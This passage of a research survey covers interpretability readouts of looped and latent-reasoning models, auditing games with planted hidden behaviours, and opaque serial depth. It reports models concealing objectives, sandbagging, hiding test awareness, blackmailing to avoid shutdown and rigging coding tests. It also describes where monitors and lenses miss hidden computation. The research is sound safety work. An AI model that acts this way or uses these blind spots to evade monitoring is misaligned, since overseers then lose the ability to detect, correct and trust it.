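Huginn keeps its content readable in another way, by recomputing it from the prompt at each recurrence. Wang and Reid replaced the encoded prompt that the core receives with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at recurrence 12, and the old answer faded within about two recurrences. The "Tokyo" that a lens shows at recurrence 14 has therefore been recomputed from the prompt, not stored since recurrence 2. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec,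 Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching difference between Huginn and Ouro when noise is added to the starting state. Noise fifty times the size of that state left Huginn's answers largely intact, while noise four times its size made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text, because Ouro receives the prompt only once.

### Three kinds of null result

Wang and Reid repeated eleven types of experiment from the original work on Claude and sorted the failures by cause. One cause is that the model sometimes cannot do the task. Huginn answered none of eight questions about a passage's author, although the lens always showed the passage's language when the question depended on it. If swapping the language had failed to change these answers, that would have been evidence about Huginn's ability, not about whether it uses the lens directions. On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate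 value worked in only 6 percent of cases, but Huginn answered just 28 percent correctly without intervention.

In other cases, the lens cannot decode enough of what is there. The researchers asked each model to keep a list of words in mind and counted how many the lens could recover. They then read the same lists by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few lens directions:

| Model | Words found by rank in the lens | Words found by the second method |
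|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Huginn | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The largest model scored lowest, and changing the method raised every score to about double or more. Such a count is at best a lower limit on what the model holds, so words missing from the lens output are not evidence that the model has lost them.

The third reason is that a lens cannot detect some content even in principle. Wang and Reid tested this by having models bring to mind an unnamed member of a category. In all three models, the intended concept was no more readable than unrelated ones. They argue that a concept the model represents but does not use has no influence on the next token, so it contributes nothing to the Jacobian. If they are right, a null result cannot show whether the concept is absent or present but unused.

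A lens can have this kind of blind spot, but the example doesn't prove it. The lens averages Jacobians over other texts, so a direction that usually affects the output still shows up on a prompt where it has no effect. The same test made the concept readable in Claude, so the three smaller models may not have followed the instruction. The stored values a and b in the four-coordinate network are a clearer case. The answer depends on both, but the lens shows neither because their effects cancel in the average.

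A different average can remove part of the blind spot. Ostrow and colleagues propose multiplying the effect at τ positions ahead by a wave before averaging:

J(ω) = average of e^(−iωτ) · ∂h(L, t + τ) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

An effect that alternates between +1 and −1 from one position to the next cancels in the ordinary lens, where ω is 0, but keeps its full size at ω = π. This was demonstrated on a small artificial task. Setting ω to π does not help with effects that reverse from one context to another, as those of a and b do.

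### Checks before trusting a null

Wang and Reid accept a lens at a given distance only if it ranks a known concept far above chance and if changing the activation along that concept's direction has the expected effect. The Qwen mapping in the table shows that overall agreement with the model's output is not a good test. They also recommend comparing layers only at equal distances from their lens targets, repeating counts with a second method, and removing several directions before concluding that a layer doesn't matter.

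Software can also produce a null result. With the wrong setting, Huginn runs all its recurrences without tracking gradients, so every Jacobian through them is exactly zero, and no error message appears. Huginn also draws a new random starting state for each run. Wang and Reid therefore fix the random seed, confirm that repeated runs match exactly, and check for a nonzero Jacobian at every recurrence.

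In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested probes on a value that was certain to be present. Each mathematics question came in ten versions that differed in a single digit, so any difference between their later activations had to come from that digit. At the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B, a probe identified the digit 92 to 97 percent of the time when the average of the ten versions was subtracted from the activations. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was right 15 to 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Training the ordinary probe on 5,249 questions raised its accuracy only to 36 percent. The digit changes the activation so little that differences between questions obscure it.

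Shalev Merin also asks for a positive control whenever an intervention finds nothing. The same intervention should work on a value the model is known to use, at the same distance and with an equally weak signal. One result on Ouro-1.4B remains open by this standard. In word problems of the form a + b − c, swapping the part of the activation that encodes a + b gave the predicted answer in about 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for a random part. The effect is too small to show that Ouro uses the sum at that position, but large enough that this can't be ruled out.

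A readout can also succeed without revealing anything that isn't already evident from the text. Probes in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted from a looped model's activations whether its answer would be correct, but a language model that read only the text often did about as well.

### Whether a loop is a step

Some looped models do have a readable chain of steps. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) studied small models that follow a chain of memorised relations from one entity to the next and receive feedback only on the final entity. Linear probes found the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. On chains of ten relations, the researchers replaced the part of the activation that encoded the current entity with the same part from another chain. Doing this in loops 2 to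 5 made the model give the answer implied by the new entity in 79 to 97 percent of cases. When the other chain had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer more than 99 percent of the time.

Loops did not match steps one to one in these models. One loop after a replacement, the next two entities had usually changed as well. When a fact becomes readable also depends on training. In models that stored facts about invented people, the facts became readable gradually if training scored only the last loop, and the more people the model had to memorise, the later this happened. If training scored every loop and gave each its own readout, the facts were almost fully readable after the first loop.

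Olszowiec and colleagues used the output layers of eight looped models to see when each token reached its final form. In six of the models, including Ouro, 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens reached it in the first loop. Huginn's tokens settled more gradually, with 33 percent final after one recurrence and 90 percent only after 8 to 11. Harder mathematics problems caused hardly any additional changes, whereas Wang and Reid report that answers to harder questions settle later. The two findings are compatible because Wang and Reid followed the answers to a few chosen questions, while Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a response. Many of those tokens are easy to predict even when the problem is hard.

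*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why later loops may add little. In many of the models studied, each layer's output settles towards a fixed value, and every loop then repeats much the same sequence of stages as an ordinary transformer.

### Models that reason in vectors

Coconut and CODI are methods for training a model to reason without text. Where a reasoning model would write a token, a model trained this way feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, typically six times before the answer. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) first checked whether the models needed these vectors. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without them, so a lens that found no steps in the vectors would not necessarily have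 missed any. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise concludes that Coconut's vectors act mainly as placeholders, because disturbing them has little effect.

On school mathematics problems, the vectors did improve the answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the unembedding to each vector and searched the top ten tokens for the steps of a known solution. They found a complete solution for 65 to 93 percent of correct answers and 24 to 36 percent of wrong ones. They found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8 percent of the time, so chance matches alone can't explain these rates. The search allowed numbers from the question to count as inputs to a step. Without this allowance, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8 and 17 percent in three of the four models, whose vectors held mostly the results of steps.

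Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, tested by intervention whether a CODI model uses such results. On three-step problems, the logit lens showed the first intermediate value at the third vector and the second at the fifth. Replacing these vectors with averages from problems with the same intermediate values left accuracy unchanged, while averages from problems with different values lowered it. The researchers then obscured the numbers in the prompt by averaging its activations over many versions, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent normally. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, so the model seems to use mostly these values from the vectors. *Scratchpad Thinking*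 describes a similar process in CODI, in which steps that store numbers alternate with steps that calculate.

Both methods train the model on written solutions, which may teach it to follow the same steps in its vectors. Cywinski and colleagues expect lenses to work less well on models that learn to reason in vectors through trial and error, without written examples.

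## Audits of models with planted behaviours: what the readouts caught and missed

When a readout finds nothing, an observer needs to know how often it misses something that is there. Researchers can't measure this on ordinary models, because nobody knows what is hidden in them. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know the behaviour try to find it. The organisers can then count hits and misses, as well as false alarms if they also include harmless models.

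### A model that flatters its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to act on the belief that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have a fixed set of biases. These supposed biases included a preference for answers that recommend bottled water and for recipes that contain chocolate. The model catered to them and concealed this objective from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators discovered the objective.

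Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reran the game with them. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 percent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, and running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Both the training data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this. The researchers also used this game to develop their agents, so success rates on other models may be lower.

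The Jacobian lens gives a sign of the same objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the lens's readouts at the start of the model's answers to neutral questions ("What is 17 times 23?"), requests that touched on a bias (a recipe for banana bread) and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt. Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a comparison model trained without the objective, or when the logit lens was applied to the trained model.

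That is a hit with no false alarms, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have had to pick them out of lists made up mostly of words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

### Where text-only tools did better

*AuditBench* is a larger test of investigators who lack such knowledge. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one further tool. It then submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

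With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best addition raised this to 58 percent without access to activations. It had a helper model write the beginnings of many documents, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

The five tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were trained against confessing by the milder of two methods. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same milder training. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by about 4 points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

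Sparse features did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. Using chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse features, it saw signs of AI governance and criticism of government, asked about policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16. But with the document-continuation tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16.

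In another case, the agent failed even though the features were relevant. The model cheated on impossible coding tasks by writing the expected test results into its program. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have drawn the right conclusion, so a low success rate isn't purely a limit of the readout. The sparse features and the logit lens results also came from a single layer and 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered a behaviour tied to particular situations.

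*AuditBench* gives no false-positive rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Ten guesses per model would produce many false accusations in a real audit. One tool, for example, pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the models then often admitted to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

### False alarms in a game about underperformance

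Another game did include harmless models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published it in December 2025 as a test of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers verify that they could do better. The other three were harmless, although two of those had odd habits such as overusing double negatives.

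A blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and apply probes. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also train the models. For each model, it gave a probability of sandbagging:

| Model | Actual behaviour | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
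| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbagging models. It cleared only Cedar, the other sandbagging model. In the second phase, it again flagged one of the two sandbagging models, along with two of the three harmless ones. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90 percent to count as catching a sandbagging model and at most 50 percent to count as clearing a harmless one. Its correct verdict on Oak rested partly on a mistake. The team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test, though Oak wasn't holding back there, and less suspicious of its results on the hacking exercise where it did hold back.

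Most of the errors came from methods that use only text. Yew consisted of a copy of a small model, which the team had been given as a trusted reference, plus extra layers that did nothing. The team found Yew's mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. In an easier practice game, in which the harmless models had no odd habits, the team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

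The probes, which the team had trained on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character, did better than the text methods. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also responded to the double negatives of Baobab and Oak. Maple scored high because the team compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations, and a larger sample removed the effect. On Oak, the probe failed a basic check because its score did not rise when the team told the model to underperform. The team was right to ignore the probe on Oak, but it also distrusted the probe's correct result on Cedar.

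Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. The most active features in Cedar and Oak included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original, harmless Llama model was one for explaining why an unethical request cannot be fulfilled, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided on whether the autoencoders would have helped the blue team.

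The most effective method used no readout. The team trained four of the five models (it had no time for Yew), each time on one correct solution to a test question, and measured how much their accuracy improved. This method exposed Cedar. It would also have raised Oak's accuracy on the hacking exercise by 35 points, but the team ran out of time to try it on that exercise. Baobab, which was harmless, also gained 10 points on one test, so an improvement does not prove that a model was holding back.

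### Noticing a test without saying so

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and its written reasoning is an increasingly poor guide to whether it has recognised one. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, the older Opus 4.5 identified tests in 12.5 percent of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5 percent. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

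To test readouts against a known behaviour, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using the Jacobian lens, linear probes and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation in words. All three came from the original model, so they contained no information about the sign's new meaning.

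The researchers report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with the sign scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect readout gives 1.

| Prompts | Jacobian lens | Probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Harmful requests with added test cues | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
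| Agent tasks with hints of testing | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

These figures overstate how well the methods work, because each column shows the best of 10 to 22 variants, chosen by its results on the same prompts. The lens variant modelled on Anthropic's had a median of only 0.53. On the reasoning puzzles, a rule that used only the prompt's first word did better than any readout in the table. Every puzzle prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

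The study reports no hit rates, but the median of 0.72 allows an estimate. If the scores with and without the sign follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gives false alarms on 5 percent of responses would catch about 20 percent of the cases in which the model noticed a test.

All three readouts did little better than guessing on the agent tasks, but the label may be inaccurate for those tasks. The original model remarked on the user's intention to test it in 27 percent of them, while the trained model added the sign in fewer than 5 percent. Across all the prompts, the sign correlated with cues that a question looked like a test question, but not with cues about the user's intentions. The trained model may therefore have recognised some tests without adding the sign.

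Gurnee and colleagues got a higher AUC, 0.85, on Claude Opus 4.6 with a score based on two words, "fictional" and "simulation". They checked the score against another readout, the natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. The 0.85 therefore measures agreement between two readouts that could make the same mistakes. Only 198 of roughly 94,000 positions showed signs of unspoken awareness, and a false-positive rate of 5 percent would add about 4,700 false alarms. The score is more useful for comparing averages. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look like real use, it fell on all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

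### The Jacobian lens in audits of Claude

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to six scenarios from safety tests of commercial Claude models. In one, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Leverage" and "threatening" appeared in the lens before the model wrote anything, as did "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words about testing, the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180.

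The directions found with the lens affect the model's behaviour, but part of this effect may come through the text the model writes. If it doesn't write "this is a test", the rest of its reasoning may lead to a different decision.

In another scenario, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them without comment, while the lens showed "fake" and "injection". When Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, the lens showed "panic" and then "fake". "Fake" appeared in four of the six scenarios and applied to the test itself, someone else's false information, the model's own invention and an approval the model had issued to itself, so an auditor who sees the word still has to find out who is deceiving whom. The case studies also include no count of how often such words appear in harmless conversations, so they provide no false-positive rate.

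In a further test, an AI investigator used the Jacobian lens to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. Other copies of the investigator used sparse autoencoders or natural-language autoencoders instead. A judge gave up to ten points per claim for the answer and the evidence. The investigator with the Jacobian lens did modestly better than the one with sparse autoencoders. It matched the one with natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts but scored lower on the other two (4.5 against 10.0, and 6.0 against 9.9).

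The reference answers came from earlier results with natural-language autoencoders, which gave that tool an advantage. In one transcript, the model answered a despairing English message in Russian. According to the reference answer, the model had represented the writer as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka" appeared. The investigator using the Jacobian lens found no sign of this and lost points, but if the reference answer was wrong, the investigator was right. No investigator worked from the transcripts alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much any readout adds to reading the text.

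### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly interpretable part of its activations. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely. The training material also affects how easily an audit finds the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of *AuditBench* models, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour, and in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations.

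Training on such documents can make related words appear in a lens's output. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model at several stages of training in which it learned to cheat on coding tasks. The words "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens output after the model had trained on documents about cheating, but before it practised coding tasks through reinforcement learning. The output may therefore have partly reflected what the model had read. These words might not appear as readily in a model that discovered cheating by itself.

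When auditors look for planted behaviour by comparing a model with its earlier version, most of the differences they find may be harmless. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It answered 98 percent correctly with hints and 38 percent without. They applied transcoders trained on the original model and looked for places where the transcoders no longer reproduced the activations, which revealed new computation in layers 20 to 23. But the part specific to the hints was about a tenth of the total change, and the method could not separate it from harmless changes in answer format.

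Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained underperformance directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason about it. A model that sandbags without such training might have to work out when and how to do it, which could show up in its written reasoning. Hit rates for planted behaviours are therefore an uncertain guide to hit rates for natural ones. For lenses, they are more likely to be too high than too low, because the training material often contains the words that a lens can show.

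### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a model has a given kind of hidden computation with probability p, that an audit detects it with probability d when it is present, and that the audit raises a false alarm with probability f when it is absent. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the computation is present becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p = 10 percent of models have the hidden computation, the audit might flag d = 80 percent of those and f = 5 percent of the rest. Of 1,000 models, 100 then have the hidden computation, and 20 of these pass the audit. Of the other 900, 855 pass. The probability that a model has the hidden computation is therefore 20/875, or about 2.3 percent, if it passes, and 80/125, or 64 percent, if it is flagged. Both figures apply only to the kind of computation that the audit looks for.

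The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 10% |

At a 5 percent detection rate, the audit raises an alarm equally often whether or not the behaviour is present, so a clean result is no evidence that the behaviour is absent. The estimated 20 percent for the Jacobian lens on evaluation awareness is not much better.

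If the detection rate is unknown, the formula can use the average of its plausible values, weighted by how likely each is. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, that average is 50 percent, which gives a 5.5 percent chance that a model has the behaviour despite a clean result. Small tests narrow the range of plausible rates only a little. One of Anthropic's agents, which looks for concerning behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. If these are a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 35 to 93 percent. With the same 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance that a model has the behaviour despite a clean result would then be between 0.8 and 7.1 percent.

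Taylor and colleagues do not estimate detection rates for the sandbagging game because they had only ten models, including those from the practice game, and one blue team. The raw results of the second phase give a detection rate of one in two and a false-positive rate of two in three. At these rates, a clean verdict would raise the probability that a model is sandbagging from 10 to 14 percent.

Repeating an audit helps if its misses are independent. With a detection rate of 80 percent, two clean results lower the probability to 0.5 percent and three lower it to 0.1 percent. But suppose that one in ten cases takes a form that none of the tests can see. On these, each test raises an alarm only 5 percent of the time, as it would on a harmless model. To detect 80 percent overall, it has to catch 88 percent of the rest. A second clean result then lowers the probability to 1.2 percent, and no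 number of further tests can bring it below

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1 percent

If the tests always miss the same 21 percent of cases and catch all the others, the detection rate is still about 80 percent, but repeating the audit leaves the probability at 2.3 percent.

Readouts that work in similar ways are likely to share blind spots. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens, for example, can both miss a quantity that has no word for it. The choice of prompts can also leave a blind spot, since only a proof could cover every input. In the model that cheated on coding tasks, the lens showed no sign of deception on prompts unrelated to coding.

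A second audit is therefore worth more if it works differently from the first. In *AuditBench*, some investigators could read summaries of conversations between the model and Petri, another auditing agent. They found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

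## Opaque serial depth: limiting hidden computation without reading activations

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret when its detection rate is unknown. A limit derived from a model's architecture avoids this problem because it holds on every prompt and doesn't depend on a readout detecting anything. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose such a limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They bound the longest chain of dependent steps a model can take between two points where a person can read its work.

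Information in a transformer moves only to later layers and later positions, so a result from the last layer gets back to the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. If a calculation needs more dependent steps than one pass through the layers allows, it has to go through the text. People can check the calculation there if the text is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

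### Counting steps

The number of layers would be the simplest measure, but "layer" has no fixed definition. A normalisation step might count as one, and an attention layer involves more consecutive operations than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a function down into simple operations called gates. In their version, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output.

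Operations that can run side by side count only once. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on takes only 10 rounds. The depth of a function is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it:

depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the network's number of parameters. Otherwise, an enormous lookup table could replace a long calculation and make it look shallow.

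Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any computation that leads from points people can read to the next such point. The readable points are usually the prompt and every token the model writes. A model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through its layers 1,000 times in sequence, but its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass.

Finding the exact depth would mean ruling out every shallower circuit of the permitted size, which is probably intractable. An upper bound is easy to get because any circuit that computes the function provides one, including the network's own program. An upper bound is safe to use in an audit, since a model with a bound of 5,000 hidden steps can't exceed 5,000, even if the bound is loose. However, a model with a higher upper bound than another isn't necessarily deeper.

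### The calculation for Gemma 3 1B

A tiny network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies ReLU, which takes 4 steps. The output multiplies and then adds four numbers in two rounds, which takes 3 steps, so the bound for the whole network is 9.

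Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same rules to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model with 26 layers and 1,152 coordinates in its residual stream. Multiplying a vector by a matrix takes one round of multiplications and then a sum of 1,152 numbers, which needs 11 rounds because 2¹⁰ is too small and 2¹¹ is large enough. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with the key vectors of those tokens. One such layer takes 169 steps:

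| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Normalise queries and keys (256 coordinates) | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Add position information and rescale | 3 |
| Compare queries with keys | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| Turn the results into weights over 512 positions | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Add up the weighted values | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Combine the attention heads | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Feed-forward block (6,912 neurons) | 12 + 2 + 14 = 28 |
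| Four normalisations of the full vector | 4 × 17 = 68 |
| Two additions to the residual stream | 2 |
| Total | 169 |

In the other four layers, attention covers the whole text of T tokens, so each takes 151 + 2 log₂ T steps. Looking up the input vectors, the last normalisation and the unembedding add 48. The total is

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

which gives 4,490 for the longest text the model accepts, 32,768 tokens.

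This figure depends on how the steps are counted. The researchers wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically from a model's code. It gives 5,728 for the same model, because it misses shortcuts such as folding the addition of a constant into a longer sum. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) of Redwood Research, in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, get 1,954. They let one gate perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, and they count the normalisations as running in parallel with other work. In the table, the four large normalisations account for 68 of the 169 steps although they do little more than rescale vectors, so the bound should not be read as a number of reasoning steps. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report their models' depth as a multiple of a known model's, using the same method for both.

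### Why filler tokens add width and not depth

In the formula for Gemma 3 1B, doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps, because each of the four layers with full attention has two sums over positions and each sum needs one more step. Adding 300 filler tokens to a prompt of 100 tokens doubles the length twice, so it raises the depth by 16. The bound of 4,490 already assumes the longest possible text, so filler doesn't raise it.

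If the filler is fixed, every dot is in the input before the run starts, so nothing from the last layer at one dot reaches the first layer at the next. As in the filler-token experiments, the dots add positions but no layers. By comparison, 300 tokens of written reasoning allow up to 300 passes in sequence, or about 1.3 million steps, with a readable token at least every 4,490 steps.

The argument fails if the model can choose its filler. If it can choose between two kinds of dot, each choice carries one bit from the last layer back to the first. The measure would still count every dot as readable, although a person would see only a row of dots.

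### Architectures that raise the limit

Reasoning in vectors instead of text multiplies a model's opaque serial depth by roughly the number of passes the model makes between readable tokens, and looping multiplies it by the number of loops. If a model can store activations in a memory, read them back in later conversations and process them further, the architecture sets no limit on its opaque serial depth.

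Recurrence does not always add much depth. Some recurrent networks, such as Mamba, update a stored state h at every token by a linear rule, which in simplified form is

h₁ = a₁h₀ + x₁, h₂ = a₂h₁ + x₂

Token by token, T updates take T rounds. But two updates can be merged into one of the same form,

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂x₁ + x₂)

and merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, takes only about log₂ T rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count Mamba as a moderate increase. The general bound for recurrent networks by Brown-Cohen and colleagues grows in proportion to T, because a nonlinear update usually offers no such shortcut.

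### DiffusionGemma: one model, two bounds

How much depends on the choice of readable points is clearest in DiffusionGemma, a Google model released in 2026. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together in up to 48 passes. Each pass hands the next one the current tokens and also a vector for every position. This vector is an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the pass has just computed. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the bound with and without the assumption that people can read what goes from pass to pass:

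| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between passes | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between passes | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The two DiffusionGemma figures describe the same weights and differ because of a judgement about the vectors. The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 passes, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third of its size.

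The baseline is also uncertain. The same program gives a depth of only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, a larger model. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that this design lowers depth. They had calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for the ordinary Gemma 3 12B. But their mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers instead of 48, and they calculated its depth for 512 tokens instead of 128,000.

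To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3 percent at each position, gave the others the same small probability and rebuilt the vectors from the result. The restricted model did as well as the original on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. On 800 user prompts, more than 85 percent of the retained tokens were guesses at the final text even in the first passes, meaning that they matched or resembled the token that ended up at that position or within ten positions of it.

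The benchmarks therefore did not require what the restriction removed. But the retained tokens kept their exact probabilities, which could carry information that a list of words doesn't show. The benchmarks also gave the model no incentive to hide information there.

In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any last digit that is a 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The finished answer omits this necessary step, so the figure of 1.1 applies only to observers who can read every pass.

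On a standard set of tests, monitors that read only the finished output did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. But the answers in these tests ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks one after another, like an ordinary model, so the tests show less about what a monitor can miss within one block.

### Deciding before training what counts as readable

Sheffield and colleagues want a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model, without testing whether anyone understands the result. They count a written token as a readable point under three conditions:

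1. Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
2. Later training did not add new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
3. Nobody modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else, such as another model's activations.

They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer with L layers, d coordinates and a text of S tokens, it is roughly

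NLS depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 from their detailed count. They found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

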